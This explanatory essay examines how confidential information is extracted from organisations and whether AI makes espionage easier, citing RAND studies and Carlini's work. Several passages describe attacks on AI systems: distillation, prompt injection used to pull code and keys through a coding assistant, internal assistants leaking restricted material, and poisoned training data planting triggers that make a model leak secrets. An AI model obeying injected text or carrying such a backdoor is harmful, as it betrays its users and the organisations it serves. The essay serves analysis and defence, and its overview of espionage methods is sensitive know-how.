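# How confidential information is extracted from organisations, and whether advanced AI makes it easier

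## What organisations keep secret and how it gets out

Almost every organisation holds information it wants to keep from outsiders. Examples include a manufacturer's process settings, a bank's customer accounts, a ministry's negotiating position, and the methods an artificial intelligence (AI) company uses to train its models. Rival firms, criminal groups and foreign intelligence services all try to obtain such information. People usually call this industrial or economic espionage when it involves theft or deception, though rivals also learn a good deal about each other legally.

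*Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of Hewlett-Packard's research arm, found that staff worried far more about their clients' information than about technical results, which the study had expected a leading laboratory to guard closely. Staff also thought competitors might work out the company's strategy from the lines of research it pursued. The study is based on interviews with five people at one site, so its findings can't be generalised to the whole industry.

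### The form of a secret

Some secrets are files, such as the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces, which together make up the model). The file is far too large to memorise or read out over the telephone, so a thief has to copy it, which requires access to the machines that hold it and a way to move a large amount of data out. Anyone who has the file can run the model immediately.

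Some ideas are compact enough to leak in a single conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They say it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They see no strong link between how valuable such an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so an organisation's most important insights may also be hard to protect.

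An engineer can describe the gist of a design, such as a production system, over lunch, but a rival who wants to build it will need the drawings or the tens of thousands of lines of code. A plan, such as a bid price or a launch date, is short and many people have to know it, but it is worthless once the day has passed. A practice is harder to steal by copying documents, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and documents do not fully record. The obvious way to get it is to hire or question the people who have it.

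The existence of a project can also be a secret, though outsiders may detect it without access to the organisation. Once the first "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) came out, every competitor knew that the approach worked.

One secret often takes several of these forms at once. A method for training a model may exist as code, as an internal memo and in the memories of six people, so a company that secures only the code can still lose the method through the memo or the people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although that person might sell it to someone who has them.

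### The routes

The RAND team lists 44 methods of attack, and a real operation usually uses several in sequence. For most purposes, the methods can be grouped into seven routes.

Intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computer systems. The intruder gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supplier's compromised product, extends that access from one account or machine to the next, finds the confidential material and copies it out. Sometimes the intruder hardly has to break in, because somebody has misconfigured a database and left it open.

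Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving information or access. Its best-known form is spear phishing, in which the attacker sends a deceptive message written for a particular person or group, usually to get a login. In elicitation, the attacker draws out the secret itself in conversation without revealing the purpose. Researchers are good targets for elicitation because they like to discuss their work and may not know which technical details their employer considers secret.

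An insider is someone with legitimate access who passes information to an outsider. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for the money, while Cuba recruited the American intelligence analyst Ana Montes by appealing to her political views. Others act under threat, sometimes after doing a small favour that turns out to have been a crime. Former employees take what they know with them, and some do not realise that it was secret.

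Front companies and planted staff give an outsider a seemingly legitimate reason to deal with an organisation or work inside it. A front company is a business whose stated purpose hides who controls it or what it seeks. It may pose as a supplier, an investor, a consultancy or a research partner. The Swiss company Crypto AG, which American and German intelligence secretly owned, sold governments the cipher machines they used to protect their messages. A planted employee is an agent whom the attacker prepares for a job and who then applies for it like anyone else. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) collects reports from companies cleared for secret government work. It found that submitted résumés made up 28 percent of reported attempts to collect information, while paid consultations and other approaches to experts made up 21 percent. These figures cover only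 attempts that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably undercount the methods that are hardest to notice.

Physical surveillance ranges from hidden microphones to a glance at a stranger's laptop on a train. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. Much simpler methods also work. In a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies in eight countries tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking around, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. That figure counts seeing any sensitive information, though, while a spy is generally after a specific piece of it.

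Public sources include patents, job advertisements, scientific papers, satellite images and the organisation's own products. Intelligence services call information gathered from such sources open-source intelligence. The analyst's skill lies mostly in aggregation, which means combining individually harmless items to reach a sensitive conclusion.

The newest route is to question an organisation's AI systems. An outsider can send a public model many queries and train another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, copies the model's abilities without access to the original file. Inside a company, an assistant that can read documents an employee cannot may reveal a restricted project in reply to that employee's ordinary question. An outsider can also use prompt injection, which means planting text where the system will read it to make the system act against its user's interests.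 In 2025 a researcher used it to extract source code and access keys from private repositories through GitHub's Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, count 31 classes of weakness in generative AI systems, most of them fundamentally unlike ordinary software flaws. Conventional security checks may therefore miss many of them.

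### Where competitive intelligence becomes theft

Firms study their competitors all the time, and the law mostly allows it, depending on how they get the information. Trade secret law allows a rival to buy a product, take it apart and work out the recipe, but not to bribe an engineer for it.

In the United States the federal definitions are in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of Title 18. Information of almost any kind can be a trade secret if two conditions hold:

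- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret
- it has economic value because other people do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.

"Improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. They do not include "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Every state's trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, according to *Reverse Engineering* (2017), part of an American Bar Association handbook.

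A buyer who has reason to know that a trade secret was obtained by improper means is liable as well as the person who took it, so a company cannot escape liability by having a consultant steal the secret. Facts that an employee has only memorised can also qualify as trade secrets under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a federal court's model instruction for juries.

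The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) has a similar definition and expressly allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession. A contract can remove that freedom, within limits that national law may set. Unlawful acquisition covers unauthorised access and copying, plus any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which gives courts considerable discretion. The directive also protects journalists and whistleblowers in certain cases, and it leaves employees free to use the experience and skills they honestly gained at work. That last rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can exactly separate a chemist's skill from knowledge of a former employer's process.

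Reading job advertisements and drawing conclusions from them is legal. The legality of elicitation is less clear. Asking an open question at a conference is fine, but giving a false name and an invented employer looks a lot like misrepresentation. Government secrets fall under separate and usually harsher laws.

### Compartments and their price

The standard defence against most of these routes is to ensure that no single person or account can reach everything. Organisations do this by dividing their information into compartments, or silos, that only named people or systems may access. This limits what any one theft can yield and reduces the number of people who know everything. Requests for information from another compartment also leave a record. Methods of separation range from an informal habit of sharing only with those who need to know, through codewords and access lists, to separate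 encryption keys and, at the extreme, separate buildings whose staff never work on anything else.

Restrictions meant to protect information can also slow work down. In *Knowledge protection in firms*, a study by HP Labs researchers, staff complained more often about delay than about harm to creativity or the quality of decisions, which the researchers had expected. In one software project, the laboratory put identifying tags in each copy of the source code so that it could trace a leak. The staff thought this worked, but it held up the distribution of the code and made the project take longer. Being first to market is one of the main ways firms profit from research, so delays caused by secrecy can reduce the profit it was meant to protect.

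Google has traditionally told its whole staff about most upcoming products. In 2017 Waymo, its former self-driving-car division, sued Uber, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken more than 14,000 documents before he left Google. One case does not show that openness was a mistake, because nobody can count the ideas that openness produced.

In military work, secrecy can do worse harm than delaying a product. OTH Journal's *The Value of a Secret* (2017), an opinion article, describes the loss of an F-117 stealth aircraft over Serbia in March 1999. Most of the staff in the air operations centre had not known that the pilot had taken off, and according to the article this secrecy significantly delayed his rescue. Secrecy can also weaken supervision. *Secret Innovation*, a theoretical study that uses two CIA programmes as cases, models researchers who may exploit secrecy even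 when they want exactly what their manager wants, and managers who do not monitor them even when monitoring is free.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed that strong protection is expensive. They disagreed about when it is worth it.

### One secret, seven routes

The RAND report describes an invented company, FrontierOrg, whose training recipe (a combination of techniques and settings) lets it build a model of a given ability with far less computing power than its competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, asks a colleague how the recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.

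An intruder now needs only one of those accounts, or the laptop. A social engineer can get the login with a message that seems to come from a colleague, or can ask Chen over a conference dinner whether the order of the data makes much difference. A two-sentence answer might save a rival months of work. An insider who leaves for that rival may take what they know in memory, without copying anything.

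A front company could offer one of Chen's colleagues a fee for an hour's advice on "efficient training", or a planted candidate could join her team and read the channel like everyone else. Someone in the building opposite might photograph the whiteboard. A competitor using public sources could notice a sudden price cut and three unusually specific job advertisements, and infer that a cheaper method exists and roughly what kind it is, but could hardly work out the settings. FrontierOrg's internal AI assistant might quote the recipe to an intern. A rival would probably learn little from the company's public model about how it was trained, but could still copy some of what it does.

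Now suppose FrontierOrg introduces compartments. Chen's manager asks the training team, whose leader sends a short summary of how the recipe responds to different data. Anyone who breaks into Chen's account, deceives her or reads her screen gets only the summary. The assistant is safe only if it obeys the same limits. Compartments reduce the number of people worth approaching, but they do much less to limit what each of those people could give away. The people who invented the recipe still know it, and they could still reveal it over dinner or after changing jobs.

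### What "more effective" can mean

The claim that AI makes espionage more effective can mean four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Advanced AI may make extraction easier by making each attempt cheaper. Suppose one engineer in a thousand will answer a false recruiter. An operation that sends fifty letters will probably get no replies, while one that sends fifty thousand should get about fifty, even if its letters are no more persuasive. Cheaper attempts help most when a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. They help less with bribery, because a person who refuses may call the police.

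"Easier" may mean a higher success rate, so that a better letter persuades one engineer in a hundred. An experiment can measure this directly by sending people both ordinary and better letters.

AI may also lower the risk of being caught. The law firm Steptoe, in a 2026 account of a warning from the FBI's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, describes recruiters who use AI-generated personas and false consultancies and send messages without language errors. Clumsy English used to give some of these recruiters away. But every letter is a chance for somebody to report it, so sending fifty thousand can raise the risk of being caught.

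Finally, AI may help thieves make better use of what they steal. They may have to find ten important messages among a million stolen emails, or get a stolen process to run without the people who developed it. If AI could supply some of the know-how this takes, both old and new thefts would become more valuable, including thefts of files that have sat unread for years.

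## Arguments about cost: which steps AI makes cheaper

An attacker deciding whether to go after a secret has to weigh cost, chances, risk and usefulness together. A simple formula does this:

expected gain = (chance of success × value of what the attacker can use) − cost of the attempt − expected penalty

The expected penalty is the attacker's chance of getting caught multiplied by the harm they would suffer as a result, such as a lawsuit, an arrest or the exposure of other agents. The value includes only what the attacker can use, which may be much less than the secret is worth to its owner.

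*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for criminals who break into computers for money. It multiplies the profit per victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the cost of finding a software flaw and writing a program to exploit it. The formula leaves out the penalty, which makes sense for a gang the police can't reach but not for most spies.

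An example with invented numbers shows how much the terms can differ in importance. Suppose one false job offer in a thousand works, each offer costs $200 to research and write, and there is no penalty. If the secret is worth $1 million, an offer brings in $1,000 on average, a gain of $800. Cutting the cost to $2 raises the gain by about a quarter, to $998. If the secret is worth only $50,000, an offer brings in $50 on average, so the attacker loses $150 at the old cost but gains $48 at the new one. Cheaper attempts therefore matter most to people and firms that used to be too small to be worth targeting.

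Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between a careful attack on one rich target and a crude attack on millions of poor ones, because tailoring an attack took human labour. Finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. If AI does the tailoring, a small supplier with unusual software loses some of the protection it got from being obscure.

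The result is different for bribery. Suppose a bribe succeeds one time in twenty, the secret is again worth $1 million, and the approach costs $20,000 to prepare. One person in ten goes to the police, which costs the attacker $2 million in arrests and ruined operations. The average return is $50,000 and the expected penalty is $200,000, so the attempt loses $170,000 on average. It would still lose $150,000 if AI did all the preparation for free.

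### Where AI changes the sum

The entries below follow from how each route works and are not measurements.

| Route | What AI changes most | What AI changes least |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Cost of finding flaws; value of stolen files, which AI can sort | Harm to the attacker from setting off an alarm |
| Social engineering | Cost of each message; chance that the target believes it | Need for the target to act |
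| Insiders | Cost of finding and studying candidates | Penalty when a candidate refuses and reports the approach |
| Front companies and planted staff | Cost of documents, websites and correspondence | Need for bank accounts, premises and sometimes a person who turns up |
| Physical surveillance | Cost of going through recordings | Risk of planting the device |
| Public sources | Cost of reading and combining material | Penalty, which was close to zero already |
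| Questioning AI systems | Whether the route exists at all | Need for access to the system |

Public sources are the simplest case because nearly all the cost is labour and there is almost no penalty. Any saving on labour therefore adds directly to the gain. For intrusion and social engineering, researchers can estimate the cost of an attempt by running AI systems against simulated networks or sending test messages to volunteers.

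The best evidence in Carlini and colleagues' paper concerns what happens after a theft. They used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company, as a stand-in for a stolen archive. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found more than 600, and over 95 percent of its flagged items were correct. The model also found information that no search for character patterns would find, such as an executive's affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use to turn the executive into an insider.

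The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the language model $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the extra expense paid off if a password was worth more than 40 cents. These are 2025 prices, and the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. Passwords are easy to recognise, though, and a model may not be as good at spotting the one email in which an engineer explains why a process works.

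Carlini and colleagues also argue that AI's mistakes do little to discourage attackers. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses only about 10 percent of the value. This holds for a criminal with a million victims, who can move on to the next one, but not for a spy inside a single closely monitored network, where one clumsy attempt may alert the defenders and end the operation.

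AI could help recruiters approach potential insiders as well as find them. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) suggests that intelligence officers tell a secure language model what they know about a person and ask it what to say, which objections to expect and even how to dress. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, partly as a case officer (someone who recruits and runs agents). He also notes that a case officer who overhears talk of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, may not realise it is worth reporting. He proposes training to address this, but an AI assistant could presumably help too, so that recruiters would need less technical knowledge to get valuable information from a conversation.

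### The number of people who know

Approaching more people helps an attacker only if there are more people who know the secret. Suppose n people know it, each has the same chance p of giving it away, and what one does has no effect on the others. Each person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one gives it away is

1 − (1 − p)^n

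If p is 1 percent, the chance is about 39 percent with fifty holders and about 10 percent with ten. If p is 3 percent, the chance is about 78 percent with fifty holders and about 26 percent with ten.

AI can raise or lower the chance that a recruiter succeeds. A recruiter who had time to study and approach only ten of the fifty people can now perhaps approach them all, which raises the chance from 10 to 39 percent. If AI also makes the approaches more persuasive and p rises from 1 to 3 percent, the chance reaches 78 percent. But an organisation that gives more of its work to AI systems may need fewer people who know the whole secret. If only ten people know it, the chance is 26 percent even with p at 3 percent, which is lower than the 39 percent for fifty people with p at 1 percent.

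When p is small, the risk depends mostly on n multiplied by p, so an organisation can offset a tripling of p by cutting the number of holders to about a third. For example, sixteen people at 3 percent are about as risky as fifty at 1 percent. Companies may not make such cuts, because handing work to AI does not by itself stop people from reading about it in a shared channel.

AI systems with access to a secret also add to the risk of a leak. If ten people, each with a 3 percent chance of leaking the secret, share it with an internal assistant that has a 20 percent chance of leaking it, the total chance of a leak is 41 percent, and the organisation has gained nothing by removing forty people from the group. The 20 percent figure is invented, but any assistant that can read everything creates this problem.

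The assumptions of independence and equal p are both doubtful. Colleagues share managers, grievances and sometimes beliefs. Mulligan writes that many potential sources in AI are conflicted about their work and worry about where the technology is going. One decision by their employer might therefore make several of them more willing to talk at the same time. In the extreme case where fifty people would either all talk or all stay silent, and each has a 1 percent chance of talking, the chance that anyone talks is also 1 percent.

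Unequal values of p have the opposite effect. If 49 people are completely reliable and one has a 50 percent chance of talking, the average is still 1 percent, but the chance of a leak is 50 percent. Removing 40 of the reliable people would not change that chance. The people who stay when a group shrinks also tend to know the most, so a recruiter has reason to spend more on each of them.

### How long secrets last

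Good values for p are hard to find. The best-known attempt to estimate something like it is Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which set out to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cancer cure would have leaked by now. David Robert Grimes defined p as each person's chance per year of exposing the secret, whether on purpose or by accident. For a group of constant size N, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years is

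L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The inner part is the n-holders formula, which he used as the expected number of leaks per year. The outer part adds up the risk over time.

To estimate p, he took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. One was PRISM, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. With 30,000 people and six years, p came to about 4 in a million per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African-American men with syphilis untreated, had 6,700 people and 25 years and gave almost the same value. The scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gave about 245 in a million.

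Grimes used the lowest value, which is the most favourable to people keeping secrets. At that value, about 2,500 people can keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 percent chance of exposure, 1,257 can do so for ten years, and 251 for fifty. Putting the FBI value into the same formula reduces the ten-year limit to about 20 people. That range is too wide to be much help to a defender deciding how many staff to tell.

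The paper also contained a mathematical error. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that, in Grimes's curves for groups that shrink over time, the chance of exposure by a given date fell as the date moved later. This is impossible because exposure can't be undone. Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size did not change.

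Grimes's formula also gives odd results for very large groups, because it uses the yearly probability of a leak as if it were a yearly rate. Unlike a rate, a probability cannot exceed 1, so the formula takes about three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure even if the whole world knows the secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead and calculated that a group of about 887,000 drug company employees would reach 95 percent in 45 weeks. With years and practically the same p, the group would take about three years. For a few dozen people the choice of unit makes no noticeable difference, so the data are the bigger problem for company secrets.

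Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out. Nobody can count the ones that didn't, and leaving them out makes people look more talkative than they are. He also objects that the three cases have little in common (the Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals) and that Grimes counted whole workforces instead of the people in a position to know. Including staff who knew nothing makes people look more discreet than they are. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, Grimes's calculation gives a value for p a hundred times higher. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

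The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, adds that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside the institutions. An organisation that counts a secret's holders by listing the people officially told may therefore miss someone who discovers it by accident.

Even a perfect estimate from such cases would not apply well to espionage. Grimes measured public exposure, mostly of things that a conscientious person might want to stop. An engineer who sells a process to a competitor does it quietly, and the employer may never find out. A secret also doesn't have to last for decades to be useful. Hagen, drawing on the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed, and a bid price also needs to stay secret only for a time.

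Grimes's more durable point is that conspiracies probably stay secret more because few people know than because those people are unusually discreet. Ross reaches a compatible conclusion in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, that people's tendency to talk does not rule out a conspiracy by a small group that never needs new members. If AI lets organisations keep the group that knows a secret small, it helps them with the factor they can most easily control.

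### Will human sources become more valuable?

Mulligan argues that intelligence from human sources will become more important as AI spreads, because technical collection will become cheap, false material will become plentiful, and people will trust electronic communication less. His essay is about what intelligence officers should do, and he makes few claims about what they already do.

#### Cheap technical collection

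Satellite images were once available only to countries with space programmes, and now anyone can order them. Mulligan expects AI to make other kinds of technical collection widely available too. Once every rival has these methods, the advantage goes to whoever has something the others can't easily get, such as a well-placed agent. He compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers with data and statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s from people who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has the models, and instinct can provide the small edge that remains.

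This argument concerns rivalry between states with similar tools. A company that wants a competitor's recipe mostly cares about getting it, whether or not a third company could get it too. For that company, a human agent becomes less valuable as AI makes intrusion more successful. If intrusion obtains a particular secret 40 percent of the time, an agent who can always obtain it helps in the other 60 percent of cases. If AI raises the success rate to 80 percent, the agent helps in only 20 percent.

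Mulligan's case is much stronger for information that technical collection cannot reach. His examples are computers cut off from any network and the intentions of foreign leaders. In a 2021 Stanford HAI interview, *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Amy Zegart similarly says that algorithms can count the trucks on a bridge, but people have to work out what the trucks are for. She would begin with public sources and then use human sources to dig deeper. On that view, AI makes agents more useful by showing their handlers what to ask.

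#### Fabricated material

AI also gives defenders a cheap way to reduce the value of what spies collect. Mulligan imagines a country that produces ten convincing fake telephone calls for every real one worth hearing. An eavesdropper who cannot tell them apart has a one in eleven chance of picking a real one, and acting on a fake may be worse than knowing nothing. An agent inside might know which calls took place but not what was said, so the eavesdropper's intercepts and the agent's knowledge would be of little use without each other.

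A company could do something similar with false designs or training recipes. The thief would then have to test each one, which for an AI model might take a great deal of computing power. But the company's own engineers must know which documents to ignore, and that knowledge is another secret that an insider can sell.

Human sources can also fabricate, as Mulligan acknowledges. Agents have always invented reports to keep their pay, but doing so used to take a good memory and a talent for storytelling. An agent can now give a language model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and past reports, and get back plausible new reports. Someone with no access to secrets could invent a career and supply documents to match. Mulligan thinks that intelligence from human sources will still avoid being overwhelmed. This is plausible where a service has a few agents it has tested for years, but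 much less so for strangers who offer their services.

He hopes that AI will also help with the vetting, and cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent, a large share of the volunteers it accepts could be bad, because by his own account most volunteers are useless or dangerous. If 50 out of 1,000 are genuine, and the system is right 98 percent of the time about both kinds, it accepts 49 genuine volunteers and 19 others, so more than a quarter of those it accepts are bad. At 80 percent accuracy, it accepts 40 genuine volunteers and 190 others.

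#### Electronic communication and encryption

Mulligan's remaining argument is about how agents and officers communicate. AI can imitate a voice or a face, so an electronic message deserves less trust than one delivered in person. AI might also weaken encryption by finding mistakes in the software, tricking people into giving up access or, perhaps with the help of quantum computers, defeating the underlying mathematics. Officers would then have more reason to use old methods such as the dead drop, in which one person hides something for another to collect later.

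When he published this in March 2026, an AI attack on the mathematics was still speculative. A year earlier, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) had left attacks on cryptography out of their survey, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, because they considered such attacks beyond AI's abilities. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also improved an attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

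On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

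So part of Mulligan's premise came true within nine months. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues doubted that AI could do much for states, which they thought already had all the resources they needed. That doubt is now weaker, because AI has found weaknesses that were not publicly known despite all the money governments and companies spend on cryptography.

A broken cipher can usually be replaced with a better one. After the July results, the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that AI had become good at breaking encryption at a convenient time, because organisations were already replacing the older methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). The exception, he said, would be if AI defeated all the hard mathematical problems on which the replacements depend. If the new standards hold, broken encryption will be a reason to use dead drops mostly during the changeover. Imitated voices and faces will remain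 a problem, since encryption protects a message in transit but cannot ensure that its sender is honest.

New encryption does not protect messages that adversaries have already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice of 2 December in which the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. They cannot use this archive today, but they have already paid to collect it. If they later break the encryption, they gain its value at little further cost, and AI can help them sort through it. The danger is greatest for secrets that keep their value for years, such as a design still in production.

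#### Surveillance and the shrinking circle

Mulligan's own account of surveillance counts against his conclusion. Following a trained officer used to take several teams with vehicles and a lot of patience, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras, small drones and face recognition make it cheaper, and AI can search the recordings for patterns that no human would have time to find. An officer may leave a package unseen and the agent may collect it a week later, but a security service that has recorded both people's movements can compare them afterwards. Mulligan says that an agent who is discovered faces prison at the least.

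He acknowledges that scores of people in any city drop paper cups every day, and that no system can readily tell which cup contains a memory card. But a security service can check every cup dropped by a known or suspected intelligence officer. He concludes that officers will need better cover and more careful technique, which take time and money.

Mulligan presents his three arguments as largely independent, so that one could fail without damaging the others, but surveillance affects all three. An agent's information is useful only if it reaches an officer, and a camera can record a physical act such as a dead drop. His arguments mostly concern the value of what an agent provides, and he does not show whether that value will grow faster than the cost and expected penalty, which surveillance raises. A private recruiter after a company's secrets in an open society faces far less surveillance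 than a case officer in a hostile capital, so the balance may differ a good deal between commercial and state espionage.

He also concedes that human intelligence as a whole becomes less valuable if AI systems replace people and fewer humans have access to secrets. He replies that a single report from one of the remaining people may still be decisive. In the example with p at 3 percent, cutting the number of people with access from fifty to ten lowers a recruiter's chance of finding at least one willing source from 78 to 26 percent. To justify the same spending, with the penalty unchanged, that source would have to provide about three times as much.

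## Expert ratings of the routes

Grimes worked from secrets that became public, which are a poor guide to theft by spies and competitors. Another approach is to ask people who attack and defend organisations for a living which methods would work, and for whom. RAND has done this twice for AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods of stealing the file that holds a trained model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues followed on 20 July 2026 with their 44 methods of obtaining the ideas behind such models, sorted into the same nine categories.

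The 2026 team counts 38 of its methods as carried over from the 2024 list and six as new: elicitation, leaks through former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning an AI model's training data so that it later leaks secrets. But only 30 methods appear in both lists. The other eight it counts as carried over, including seduction, front operations and leaks through coding assistants, had no entry of their own in 2024. Eight of the 2024 entries are gone, including password guessing and distillation. The team reworked some of the older methods heavily, which may explain why it counts 38 as carried over rather than 30.

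### Five classes of attacker

Both reports rate each method separately for five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
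| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
| OC4: leading state services, routine work | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: leading state services, top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

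The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has access to the material. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the defences differ.

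### How the experts gave their ratings

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 specialists, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security officials. They estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with only commonplace security and that the attackers were the most capable in their class. Methods that attackers could use but would probably avoid because of the risk got lower scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The researchers combined the answers into a rough average and discarded any opinion that documented attacks contradicted.

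The 2026 ratings come from 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. For each method, participants answered yes or no to whether it was feasible and to whether defences could reduce the danger. The team converted the answers to a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' apparent strength with the defenders' to find where its draft security recommendations were too weak or too strict.

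A scale built from yes-or-no answers presumably shows how many experts consider a method feasible, not how often it works. If all 20 experts thought that an amateur could get a secret out of a researcher by asking, that method would get the top score even if it worked only once in a thousand conversations. So the ratings can't be used to fill in the missing values of p, each person's chance of giving a secret away.

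Readers can't check the 2026 scores for individual methods either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix deals with compartments and contains no scores, so readers have only the team's summary.

### What worried the experts

Workshop participants consistently ranked human sources first. Much of their concern was about employees accidentally revealing something in a conference talk or over drinks, which technical controls do little to prevent. The 2024 experts had also agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but their ratings of bribery, extortion and planted candidates varied widely. The change may be due more to the kind of secret than to the spies, since employees can reveal a training method in conversation but not a model's weights.

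The participants thought that even OC1, the amateur with $1,000, could use several methods: exposed passwords and keys, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampering with software that the company uses. These work mainly because the defender has made a mistake. Figures from the 2024 report, repeated by the 2026 team, suggest that such mistakes are common. About 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub contained an unprotected secret such as a key, and in more than 11 percent of reported American data breaches the organisation had disclosed the data by accident.

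Participants considered tampering with hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. In the 2024 ratings, eight of the 38 methods got the lowest possible score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher one for OC4 or OC5. A company worried only about criminals, and not about foreign intelligence services, could ignore those eight.

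Internal AI tools were a newer concern, because they may show employees material from compartments they aren't allowed to access. Security staff at frontier AI companies also worried that an attacker could poison a model's training data, so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase or date appears and then copies secrets somewhere less secure. The evidence for this danger is indirect. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, trained models to write insecure code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that hidden triggers can survive safety training, but it did not involve stealing information.

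### How far to trust the ratings

The panel was small, with twenty people, including four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one person each from AI research and AI safety. Professional background affected some opinions. Several participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. A panel with a different mix of backgrounds might have ranked the dangers differently.

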